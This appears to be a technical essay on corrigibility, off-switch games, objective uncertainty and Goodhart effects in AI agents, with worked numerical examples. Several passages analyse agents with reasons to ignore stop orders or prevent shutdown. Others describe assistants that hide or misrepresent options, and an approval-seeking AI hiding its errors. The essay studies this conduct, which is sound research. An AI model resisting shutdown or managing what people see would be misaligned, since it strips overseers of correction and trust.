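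The robot can stop deferring on some questions before it finishes learning. Deferring to a person who is wrong 10% of the time has an expected value of 1.37. Suppose the robot can instead study records of the person's past choices for free, and the records are as informative as a test with a noise variance of 4. If it then decides by itself, the expected value is 1.46. It does better still if it studies the records first and asks the person only when its estimate is near zero. If the person's mistakes are independent of what is in the records, the robot then asks about 38% of the time, acts without asking 37% of the time, and switches itself off the other 25%.

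So an agent can want information from people without accepting their control. It can switch to a source that is easier to consult, or get their answers and then act without deferring to them further.

Even when the robot does ask, the off switch adds nothing to the value of the answer. A robot free to ignore the answer never expects to do worse than one that must obey it. With a spread of 3.46 and a person who is wrong 10% of the time, both expect 1.37, because the free robot would choose to obey. With a spread of 0.5, the robot that must obey expects 0.48, and the free robot expects 0.50 because it would simply act. In this game, an expected-value maximizer has no reason to want people to have the power to enforce their decisions, and sometimes has a small reason to prevent it. Agents that consult a human mentor out of pessimism ask for a different reason.

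Watching people may leave some uncertainty that never goes away. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses an assistant that infers a person's goal from what they do, when every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose a person likes only tea, and the assistant thinks it equally likely that they like tea and coffee equally. Seeing them order tea raises its belief in the true goal from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, if the true goal has $k$ best actions, the other goal has $m$, and the assistant starts with belief $b$ in the true goal, a perfectly rational choice brings that belief to

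$$\frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m},$$

which is below 1. More orders of tea would help, but only if someone who liked both would sometimes order coffee. If the two goals have exactly the same best actions, the assistant learns nothing by watching.

This limits Yudkowsky's argument, because an agent that can't finish learning by observation may still have a reason to ask people, as long as the goals it hasn't ruled out recommend different actions.

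### When people state the objective later

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) analyse the "delayed specification game", in which people reveal the objective only after the agent has begun to act. In their version, the agent can learn nothing about the objective until people reveal it. In one example, a driver without a passenger waits where many likely customers are easy to reach.

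Once the agent has heard the objective, it should simply maximize it, so the open question is what it should do before then. Write $s_i$ for the state at step $i$, $\bar R$ for the mean reward, $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $V^*_R(s)$ for the most that the agent could earn from state $s$ if it knew that the objective was $R$. If people state the objective at step $t$, a plan is worth

$$E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i) \;+\; \gamma^t\, E_R\big[V^*_R(s_t)\big]\Big].$$

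The agent trades off the two terms. The first is what it earns while it waits, measured by the mean reward. The second is its ability to pursue whichever objective it then hears. Turner and colleagues call a rescaled version of this ability POWER.

Suppose the value of option C, the permanent option with a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 3.46, is uncertain only because the agent doesn't know the objective. A is worth 1 in each of ten periods, and committing to C at the start is worth 15. If people state the objective after six periods, waiting is worth 6 × 1 + 4 × 2.65 = 16.6, so the agent waits. If they state it after seven, waiting is worth 14.95, so the agent commits to C immediately. This is the irreversibility effect applied to information about the objective.

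It also explains why such an agent would limit its side effects. A robot crossing a room might save time by breaking a vase. If people may later say that the vase mattered, the robot does better to go around it.

Turner and colleagues derive a penalty for side effects from this. If people have a fixed probability $p$ of stating the objective at each step, the agent can maximize the mean reward minus a penalty for losing the ability to pursue other objectives, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. The weight on the penalty is

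$$\lambda = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This weight approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 0. It is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, and it grows without bound only as $p$ approaches 1. The agent therefore becomes *less* conservative when it expects people to correct it later. Their paper mistakenly says that the weight grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0, and concludes that the agent becomes more conservative. But their main theorem implies that an agent whose correction is delayed indefinitely can't do better than maximize the mean reward, which agrees with the corrected limit. In the example with C, the agent likewise stops waiting when the objective will come too late. Designers who are slow to tell an agent what they want should expect it to take fewer precautions in the meantime.

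They tested the idea in two gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In Options, the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In Damage, it has to avoid bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth. An ordinary agent maximized only the reward for reaching the goal. A second agent used attainable utility preservation (AUP), an existing method that penalizes changes in an agent's ability to pursue a set of randomly generated objectives. This experiment used 20 objectives.

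Each agent acted for ten steps without knowing the true objective. Turner and colleagues then added the reward it had earned under that objective to the most it could still earn. The table shows how much higher the AUP agent's total was than the ordinary agent's.

| True objective | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives: AUP agent ahead | 78% of the time | 49% of the time |
| 1,000 random objectives: average lead | 15.59 | 1.22 |
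| 1,000 random objectives: median lead | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that | −2 | −20 |

For scale, a reward of 2 on every future step adds up to 500 with their discount factor of 0.996. The large leads are unsurprising, because AUP's designers, including Turner and Tadepalli, built it to pass tests like these. The AUP agent also lost very little when the true objective was the opposite of the intended one, which is more interesting because it suggests that the agent had kept its options open. The results on random objectives are good in Options but no better than a coin toss in Damage, and Turner and colleagues say they don't know why.

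The experiments also don't test the part of the theory most worrying for safety. A switched-off agent can't pursue any objective, so the second term in the formula gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing its surroundings with people may prevent them from correcting it, and that one that wanders too far may be hard to reach. Their model leaves this out by assuming that the agent can't affect when people state the objective.

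AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, whereas under the theory an agent that solved the game would welcome gains. When Turner and colleagues changed AUP to penalize gains and reward losses, the agent behaved as before. The gridworlds are evidently too simple to show how these incentives differ.

### When the true objective is missing

The robot in the off-switch game stops on request because it treats the request as evidence about the objective. This works only if the robot interprets the evidence sensibly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how it can fail in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the model from which assistance games developed. If a programmer makes an error in the set of possible reward functions, the agent can lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

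Suppose, for example, that the robot considers two reward functions, and its action is worth 0.2 under one and 0.8 under the other. The action is worth −10 under the true reward function, which the robot doesn't consider. When the person orders it to stop, the robot may conclude that 0.2 is more likely than it had thought, or that the person has made a mistake. But its expected value for the action can't fall below 0.2, so it would still expect to do good by continuing even if the person repeated the order a hundred times.

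*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, gives a comic example. An AI that is supposed to pursue human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but isn't quite sure which colour that is. Such an AI could ask many questions and still be dangerous if it is unsure only about the colour.

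In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studies a robot that receives orders and tries to infer from them what the person wants. The robot can do better than simply following orders only if it sometimes departs from them. But if its model omits something the person cares about, it has a positive probability of acting badly at every stage, however long it learns.

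Carey argues that an agent's obedience to shutdown commands should depend on weaker assumptions than it does in the CIRL model, where the agent obeys only if its designers got the whole prior or the whole set of reward functions right. He would prefer a system that obeys as long as one small, verified module works, though he also finds difficulties with simple ways of building such a system.

Rohin Shah replied to these worries in a comment under michaelcohen's post on utility uncertainty. He doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling as an objection. His own objections are that it is hard to guarantee that the agent's prior includes the true utility function and that the agent interprets its observations correctly. If both problems were somehow solved, he would be content for the agent to maximize expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down, and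 he describes such an agent as "aligned but not corrigible".

Within the model, he is right. Suppose a robot has a sound prior with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, and the person overseeing it is wrong 10% of the time. The robot expects a value of 0.50 if it acts despite the person's order to stop, and 0.48 if it always asks and obeys. The person would therefore lose slightly by insisting on obedience. An agent that updates properly also treats a real attempt to shut it down as strong evidence that it is doing harm, as long as some objective it considers possible would explain the attempt.

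But the designers may not be able to tell a robot that has learned well from one whose list of possible objectives omits the true one. Both ignore the order, and both expect to do good. Suppose that if the list is wrong, the action is worth −10. Requiring obedience loses about 0.02 per decision when the robot is right, and prevents an average loss of 9 when it is wrong, because the person stops the action 90% of the time. The designers should therefore want an obedient robot if they think there is more than about a 0.2% chance that the list is wrong in this way. The robot can't make this calculation, because it gives no probability to an objective that isn't on its list. This is a reason to want corrigibility as well as objective uncertainty, and it is compatible with what Shah says.

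### Assistants that manage what people see

In an assistance game, the assistant has the same objective as the person. Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that the assistant can still choose to give the person less information when it could just as easily give more.

Often it wouldn't. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software on a computer where someone has turned off error messages. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed, so a person who can't tell which happened shouldn't run the experiment. The best assistant turns the messages back on, which raises the expected result from 0 to 0.5. An AI system that has learned to maximize people's approval may instead have a reason to hide its errors.

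But Emmons and colleagues find three incentives for an assistant to interfere with what people observe.

- The assistant may know something that it can't say. A person is choosing from a list of available software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. It hides the incompatible versions, and the person then picks one that works.
- It may want to learn what the person prefers. If a person is choosing between two machines of the same kind, the assistant can make one look like a different kind. The choice then tells it which kind to pick for the person later.
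- The person may decide better with less detail. In their model, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. A summary that says which of two commands is better leads to an average result of 3.93, while a manual that also says by how much leads to 3.86.

The first incentive is consistent with Good's theorem about free information, because a person who knows how the assistant filters the list can infer which versions are compatible, and so learns something from the short list that the full list wouldn't reveal. Counting such inferences as information, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't reduce the person's information. They also prove that if the person and the assistant can exchange messages freely, some optimal pair involves no interference of any kind. These results assume that the person also plays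 optimally, and the third incentive arises when the person doesn't.

The machine example shows most clearly how seeking information can conflict with respecting someone's choices. The assistant misrepresents the options to learn about the person.

In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a person chose one of five products, each worth the sum of two attributes. The person saw one attribute of every product. An assistant saw the other attribute of some products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, hiding products only did harm. Hiding became more worthwhile as the assistant knew more. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which left the person only one to choose.

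All this interference helps the person, because the assistants in these models share the person's objective exactly. An assistant with the wrong list of objectives could have the same incentives to interfere, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that interference by an imperfectly aligned assistant might be harmful.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how well an assistant can learn. They measure assistance regret, the gap between what a person and an assistant achieve over $T$ rounds and what the best joint policy would have achieved. They compare the pair's result with a fraction $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of that best result. With their algorithms, the total shortfall from this target grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction, under standard assumptions about computational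 complexity. If the person and the assistant share a random string, the total shortfall grows only as $T^{1/2}$, so halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds instead of sixteen.

These guarantees cover results but not who is in control. They also require the person to follow a suitable algorithm. In a related setting, Hadfield-Menell shows that if the person uses actions purely as a code to tell the robot what they have learned, the two can learn as fast as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently.

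### People who can't rank the options

So far we have assumed that the person has one scale of value, even if they make mistakes in applying it. Real people often care about several things and have no fixed way of trading them off. Benavoli and colleagues argue that an agent that ignores this will mistake people's ambivalence for error.

Suppose an action is better than the alternative by 3 on one scale, such as convenience, and worse by 2 on another, such as privacy. A person choosing between them weights the two scales however seems right at the moment. If the weight on convenience averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the action looks better by 0.5 on average, but the person rejects it about 16% of the time. These rejections aren't mistakes, but to the agent they look like a 16% error rate. An agent with a spread of 0.5 defers only if the error rate is below 7%, so it would stop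 deferring to this person.

Benavoli and colleagues say that the data developers use to train language models usually has this flaw, because the people who compare two answers have to pick one. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the agent keep several utility functions instead of one. They prove that in this setting no other action beats deferring to a rational person under every utility function. They also expect such an agent to defer more often, since several utility functions are harder to learn than one.

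The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will defer. Even if no option is better than deferring, there may also be no option better than acting, so the agent could do either. Designers would still have to tell it to defer in such cases.

Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown separately. They start from Thornley's proof that an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get them to press it. Useful agents will often have one of these preferences. One possible solution is to reward the agent for doing what the person asks, whether that is shutting down or staying on. The reward must be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If compliance is worth 10 and each task is worth up to 4, compliance outweighs two tasks but not three. An infinite reward doesn't work either,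 because every plan that complies would have the same infinite value and the agent couldn't choose between tasks.

They therefore propose a lexicographic rule, under which the agent first compares plans by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties. This comes close to what Carey asked for, because an error in the agent's candidate objectives can't remove its reason to comply. It also means the agent no longer ranks plans on a single scale of expected value.

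The rule has its own problem when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as they do when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But an agent that ranks plans by their probability of compliance would still give up any amount of useful work for a one-in-a-billion improvement in the chance that its off switch works, and might spend all its time guarding the switch.

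## When the prior is wrong

An agent relies on a prior that somebody had to choose when it estimates the value of a test, tries B or defers to a person. In the running example, options like B are worth 0 on average with a spread of 4, and the agent's prior has the same figures. Suppose the prior is wrong but the options are unchanged. B's raw estimate is still 2, with a noise variance of 48, and A is still worth 1.

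| Error in the prior | Prior average | Prior spread | Posterior mean of B | Choice without a test | What the agent thinks perfect information is worth | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | A | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Average too high | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | B | 0.68 | 1.65 |
| Average too low | −10 | 4 | −7 | A | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| Spread too small | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | A | 0.09 | 1.15 |
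| Spread too large | 0 | 12 | 1.5 | B | 2.15 | 1.65 |

If the prior average is too high, the agent takes B outright. It expects 2.75 but gets 0.5 on average. It would also refuse a test that cost 1, although paying for the test would leave it 0.65 better off.

If the prior's average is too low, the agent rejects B and won't give up even 0.05 to learn more about it. A prior that is too narrow has much the same effect, even if its average is right. An agent whose prior is too wide takes B if it has to choose at once, but it is also too keen to test B, so the error does little harm when it can run a test without giving up much.

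The narrow prior seems the safest mistake here because the agent only misses a gain, but it is more dangerous when the agent's information comes from people. In the off-switch game, a robot with a spread of 0.5 would ignore an order to stop that it would obey with a spread of 3.46. If the spread of 0.5 comes from a mistaken prior, the robot ignores an order it should have obeyed.

These errors can outweigh the benefit of the correction. Over many choices between A and a new B, the agent whose prior averages 3 takes B 73% of the time and gets an average value of 0.92. It would average 1.34 by ranking the uncorrected estimates, and it would get 1 by always taking A.

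### Mixing flawed objectives

If an agent is unsure of its objective, its prior includes the list of candidate reward functions and their probabilities. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent that properly accounts for all its uncertainty about the objective would escape Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Abram Demski disagreed in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) and withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning deals with the form of Goodhart's law closest to the optimizer's curse.

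Demski points out that an average of several flawed objectives is itself flawed. The average may be closer to the truth than any of its parts, and so withstand more optimization before it fails. But he sees no reason why it wouldn't then fail just as badly.

Demski argues that averaging over candidates gives the agent only a weak incentive to hedge by avoiding plans that are terrible under any one of them. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidates, and a plan gains 1 under nine of them and loses 8 under the tenth. Its average gain is 0.1, so the agent adopts it, even though the tenth candidate might be the right one.

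Giving the true objective a reasonable weight doesn't protect it either, because the weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others and doesn't reserve a share of the resources for it. Suppose the agent divides a fixed stock of resources, and each candidate objective's value is the share spent on what it favours. The true objective has a weight of 0.4, and two false ones, which both favour something else, have 0.3 each. Each unit of resources is then worth 0.4 if spent on what the true objective favours and 0.6 if spent on what the false ones favour, so the true objective gets nothing, even though it is the most likely candidate. Only a weight above one half would guarantee it any resources.

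In a comment under Demski's post, Armstrong replied that this worst case depends on the true objective being roughly linear in resources. If losing some key ingredient is very bad under the true objective, the agent will protect it. If the example also included a loss of 10 under the true objective whenever that objective's share fell below 20%, giving up that last 20% would gain the agent 0.04 on average from the other spending but add an expected loss of 4. The agent would therefore keep the true objective's share at exactly 20%.

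The loss has to be steeper when the weight is lower. With a weight of 0.4, any loss above 0.1 protects the 20% share. With a weight of 0.01, the loss has to be above 19.6. If the true objective has zero weight, as in Carey's example of the robot whose list omits it, no loss is steep enough.

Armstrong later explained that "resources" was shorthand for a point about how the features people value combine. He thinks the best objective looks like a smoothed minimum, which rates an outcome roughly by its worst important feature. Suppose one plan scores 10 on one feature and 0 on another, and a second plan scores 4 on both. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first plan has the higher weighted average (6 versus 4), but the second has the higher minimum (4 versus 0). When designers don't know which features matter, Armstrong would take a smoothed minimum over all of them, with different weights.

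Demski agreed that some further assumption is necessary but was reluctant to make it about resources. He suggested looking at how the agent learns its candidates. Candidates that keep substantial weight have all fitted the same evidence, so they should agree a good deal, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while doing very badly by one. He doubted that this was enough, and his doubt seems justified for extreme states, since the shared evidence comes from ordinary states.

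Armstrong's reply answers the claim that any weight below one half can leave the true objective with nothing. But it helps only if the agent's candidate objectives already describe the steep losses, and someone has to know enough about human values to include them.

### Truth outside the list

Bayesian methods often depend on realizability, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski thinks this is unrealistic, because an agent is a small part of the world and can't hold a complete model of it. He also doubts that people have a true utility function that could be among the agent's hypotheses.

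Without realizability, more evidence need not settle the agent's beliefs. Suppose a person chooses tea on half of all mornings and coffee on the rest, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the rate of choosing tea is 60% and that it is 40%. After 100 mornings, ordinary chance might give 55 teas and 45 coffees. The odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis are then $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the agent is 98% sure of something false. A later run of coffees can make it equally sure of the other hypothesis, and it can keep switching between the two forever.

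Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability and proposed to secure it by definition. In his research, a specified process constructs a person's utility function from observations and normative assumptions. Its output is then the correct answer, and it lies within the set of possible answers as long as that set is large enough. He added that people's preferences about their own preferences are conditional, so designers don't need to foresee every future problem, only to define something that will detect a problem when it arises.

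Demski answered that methods that don't assume realizability would probably be more robust. They might not need such an enormous set of hypotheses, and they fit better with the possibility that people don't exactly have a utility function. Armstrong's definition also moves the difficulty to the process, which can be wrong about what people would want even if the agent carries it out perfectly.

Demski accepts that an agent that has quantified its uncertainty as well as it can should maximize expected value if the true objective is a draw from the agent's distribution, or if that distribution exactly captures its designers' uncertainty. A real system would meet neither condition, because it would have a prior that its designers only hoped was good enough.

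Demski would therefore ask for calibration, which he defines as there being no systematic way to correct the agent's estimates up or down given the estimates themselves. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this when the prior is wrong. When the agent with a prior average of 3 chooses B, it overestimates B by 2.25 on average. This continues if the agent updates on each option separately and never revises the prior. A calibrated learner would notice the shortfall and subtract 2.25 from its forecasts, which would restore the right choices. But it can learn this correction only from cases it has met often, so Demski expects rare extremes to remain a problem.

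He also worries that the agent might face an adversary, and he thinks a defence would need some randomness in the agent's choices. In an economics paper, *The Perils of Overreaction*, Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) study someone who knows how an agent updates its beliefs and designs a set of bets to make it lose. They show that the agent can lose without limit if its beliefs move further from the correct prior than the evidence justifies, but can't be exploited this way if its beliefs move too little.

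They also point out that with two possible states and two possible signals, a wrong prior always causes overreaction to one of the signals. Suppose B has a 50% chance of being good, but the agent's prior is 70%. A test is right 80% of the time. After a good result the agent should be 80% sure that B is good, but it is 90% sure. It will then accept a bet that wins 1 if B is good and loses 5 if B is bad. The expected loss is 0.2, and the agent would still accept if the stakes were a million times larger. Something similar can happen to a planner even if nobody is trying to exploit it. If it searches through enough plans, it will find the ones that look best because of errors in its prior.

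### When the best option is not the one with the highest estimate

The correction can go wrong even if the prior for the options' values is right, because the agent also needs to know how noisy each estimate is. If reliability varies enough between options and the agent can't observe it directly, an extremely high estimate is a sign that the estimate is unreliable (Denrell and Liu, 2012, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*).

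Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. Nine out of ten estimates are careful, with a noise variance of 4, and the rest are careless, with a noise variance of 384. The agent can tell them apart only by the estimates themselves.

| Estimate | Probability that it is careless | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 10% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 21% | 6.4 |
| 12 | 43% | 5.7 |
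| 16 | 92% | 1.7 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.8 |

An agent that knows all this prefers an option with an estimate of 10 to one with an estimate of 20. An agent that wrongly assigned the same average noise to every estimate would shrink them all by the same proportion and choose the option with the estimate of 20.

The *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes simulations with the same pattern. In one, the spread of each option's error is itself random, with an average of 0.3, and the true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The average true value rises with the estimate at first, then falls back toward zero for very high estimates. In another, which the team calls Goodhart's rollercoaster, an estimate can mislead without being extreme, because the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. An estimate of 0.4 usually means a true value of 0.4, but an estimate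 of 0.6 usually means an error of 1 and a true value of −0.4.

The team concludes that maximizing expected utility is always optimal for an agent with ideal beliefs, which include everything known about the objective and about where measures of it fail. An agent without ideal beliefs is also right to maximize, judged by its own beliefs. Its designers have reason to disagree, because they can expect it to maximize only an estimate of the ideal posterior mean. The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law.

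The arithmetic of the original curse also applies to errors in the prior. Suppose ten options have the same ideal posterior mean, but mistakes in the prior shift the agent's estimate of each one independently, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which will be 1.54 too high on average. One could give the agent a further prior over its own mistakes, but that prior would have errors too. The team hopes that the first correction removes some of the problem and doubts that further corrections would help.

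The best-looking plans usually lie far from the cases for which the designers have data, so the agent depends most on its prior where the designers know least. The agent may also be unable to update its beliefs about values reliably after deployment. The team's best guess is that the prior must contain the designers' knowledge of where a measure might fail, with "don't kill people" as an extreme example. The team admits it is confused about what would make a prior correct.

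### How much a proxy has to convey

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) puts a lower limit on how much people would have to tell an agent before it was safe to let it maximize. In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward function that assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent has a proxy, an approximate reward function that the designer supplied by writing it down or giving feedback. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximizes the proxy.

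They compare it with two ignorant agents. One follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The other understands the environment perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward function. It rearranges the world to suit a meaningless goal, which is usually far worse than doing nothing useful. They define a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $t$ between what these two agents achieve.

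Let $q$ be the average true reward from maximizing the best arbitrary function, plus half its standard deviation. Let $a$ be the highest attainability of any outcome, where attainability is the average probability that a capable agent could bring the outcome about if it tried. If the agent's average result is at least $t$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(t)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\big).$$

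The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward $r^*$ and the proxy $\hat r$, which is a lower bound on the number of bits the designer must send. $\mathrm{Bern}(t)$ is a coin flip that lands heads with probability $t$. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

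A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0, and one in a thousand is safe. The outcomes are sorted at random into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so for the agent to reach a safe outcome half of the time, the outcome the proxy scores highest has to be safe in about half of the groups. That takes about 4 bits per group, or 4 billion bits in total.

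Four billion bits is half a gigabyte, which isn't obviously out of reach. Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for a coding agent by supposing that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying a safe outcome takes far fewer bits than describing one completely, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine how prohibitive the requirement is.

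The independence assumption also means the agent can't learn about one outcome from another. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. They argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. They leave richer kinds of generalization to later work.

Treating the proxy as evidence is not enough for an agent to escape this limit. The proof replaces the proxy with the average true reward given the proxy, which is the posterior mean that a corrected agent would use. This replacement never makes the average result worse, but it adds no information about the true reward.

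An agent could still avoid the theorem's result, because the theorem assumes that the agent fixes its reward function before learning about the environment. Suppose that, in the simple case, 90% of ignorantly chosen policies lead to safe outcomes, although only one outcome in a thousand is safe. An agent whose prior included this fact could follow an ignorantly chosen policy with an expected value of 0.9, and would depart from it only for a policy it expected to be better. With a correct joint prior over the environment and the true reward, it could never do worse on average than the ignorant policy.

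This is close to Dearnaley's first argument, that the present world is much better for people than a random arrangement would be. The theorem therefore shows how much depends on whether the agent's prior includes that connection. Marklund and colleagues mention three possible remedies that they haven't analysed: inferring the designer's preferences from the environment, asking the designer, and receiving continued feedback.

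Limiting the agent can provably help. If the best ignorant policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the proxy conveys, some proxy and some sufficiently weak degree of optimization together beat the ignorant policy. The proof shows only that a small enough step in the right direction is an improvement, so a designer can't use it to determine how much optimization to allow.

### Signs of a wrong prior

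Some errors in the prior make results fall short of forecasts on average. When the agent with a prior average of 3 chooses B, it expects 3.14 on average but gets 0.89. Individual results scatter around their forecasts with a standard deviation of about 3.46, so a shortfall of 2.25 is hard to detect from one choice. The average shortfall is about twice its standard error after ten choices of B, and nearly three times after twenty.

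The pattern of the shortfall helps show which part of the prior is wrong. If the prior average is too high, the shortfall is 2.25 whatever the agent forecast. If the prior spread is 12 instead of 4, the agent gets only a third of what it forecast, so the shortfall grows with the forecast. This doesn't help if the agent's first choice of B is fatal or permanent.

A prior that is too pessimistic leaves no such evidence. If the prior's average is −10, the agent takes B only when its raw estimate is above 34, which happens about once in 100,000 choices. Otherwise it takes A, expects 1 and gets 1, so its predictions match its results even though it keeps missing better options.

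The error shows up only if someone tests options the agent has stopped investigating. By its prior, an option like B has a 0.6% chance of being worth more than 0, but half of them really are. If two such options were picked at random and both turned out to be worth more than 0, the agent would have given that result a 1-in-26,000 chance. Testing would also reveal the error in a prior with a spread of 1, which gives a 0.3% chance to a value more than 3 away from 0 in either direction, when the true frequency is 45%. The agent places almost no value on these tests, so its designers have to require them and find safe substitutes for options that would be dangerous to try.

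Errors in the list of possible objectives are harder to catch, because the agent scores its results with the same flawed candidates it used to choose its actions. If every candidate rates an action as good, the results look good too. People's objections can still reveal the error. If an agent believes its overseers are wrong 10% of the time, its model implies only a 1 in 10,000 chance that they would reject such an action four times in a row. Its designers can set an alarm for runs of objections this unlikely under its model. The alarm is weaker evidence if all four objections come from one person, who may have made the same mistake each time.

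## Adding caution deliberately: risk aversion and pessimism

Checking the prior reveals an error only after several bad results, and even one may be unacceptable. Designers can also guard against undetected errors by making the agent more cautious than its own estimates justify.

Suppose the agent has a single choice between A, which is certainly worth 1, and C, which has a posterior mean of 1.5 and a spread of 3.46. The corrected agent takes C. Designers who want it to take A instead can change how it scores options.

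- With concave utility, the agent maximizes the average of a utility that rises more and more slowly as value increases, so a loss counts for more than an equal gain. One standard choice is $u(x) = -e^{-\rho x}$, where a larger $\rho$ means more risk aversion. If an option's value follows a bell curve, the agent then ranks it by $\bar v - \rho s^2/2$. C scores $1.5 - 6\rho$, so the agent takes A once $\rho$ is above about 0.083.
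- With a penalty on spread, the agent ranks options by $\bar v - ks$, where $k$ is now the size of the penalty. C scores $1.5 - 3.46k$, so the agent takes A once $k$ is above about 0.14. For a bell curve this is the same as ranking by a lower confidence bound, a value that the option will exceed with some chosen probability. A penalty of 0.14 corresponds to a probability of only 56%.
- With a worst-case rule, the agent scores an option by its lowest value under any hypothesis in a chosen set. Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 90% and makes C worth 2.65, while another has a probability of 10% and makes it worth −8.9. (The mean and spread are the same as before.) If the set includes both hypotheses, C scores −8.9 and the agent takes A. If the designers left out everything with a probability of 10% or less, C scores 2.65 and the agent takes C.

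The rules can all lead to A here, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose someone offers the agent a free ticket with a 1% chance of paying 100. An agent with concave utility accepts it, because the ticket can't leave it worse off. The ticket's average value is 1 and its spread is 9.95, so an agent that subtracts 0.15 times the spread gives it a score of −0.49 and would rather have nothing. The small chance of a large gain counts against the ticket because it increases the spread.

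### A bound that depends on the number of options

Dearnaley's version of the lower bound becomes stricter as the agent compares more options. If the agent is unsure about roughly $n$ independent quantities, it ranks each option by a value that it thinks the option will exceed with probability $1 - 1/n$. In his example the agent compares 500,000 goals, each with its own mean and standard deviation, so $n$ is about a million and the probability is 99.9999%. The table applies the rule to C, assuming a bell curve.

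| Uncertain quantities | Confidence level | Penalty $k$ | C's score | Mean that C would need to beat A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.28 | −2.9 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.33 | −6.6 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.09 | −9.2 | 11.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 4.75 | −15.0 | 17.5 |

In a later comment, Dearnaley suggests subtracting five standard deviations as a rule of thumb and cites Smith and Winkler for the same idea. But Smith and Winkler's method subtracts nothing for spread or for the number of competing options, so if the prior is right, an agent that follows Dearnaley's rule gives up value for no statistical reason.

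The rule makes more sense if the prior may be wrong. The agent's posterior means then contain errors, and when it picks the highest of a million otherwise equal options, the error in that option's mean averages about 4.86 standard deviations. Dearnaley's multiplier of 4.75 is close to this, but he applies it to the spread of the option's value, while the curse depends on the spread of the errors. If those errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent should subtract about 2.4 from C, but Dearnaley's rule subtracts 16.5. His rule is easier to apply, though, because the agent can calculate the option's spread, while nobody knows the size of the errors in its prior.

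Dearnaley warns that real distributions often have fatter tails than a bell curve, so an agent needs to model in detail how each option could go badly. An agent that uses a 99.99% bound should track hypotheses with a probability as low as 0.01%, which takes a lot of computation. Dearnaley later pointed to infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of agents that assume the worst where they can't assign probabilities, as a formal version of what he had in mind.

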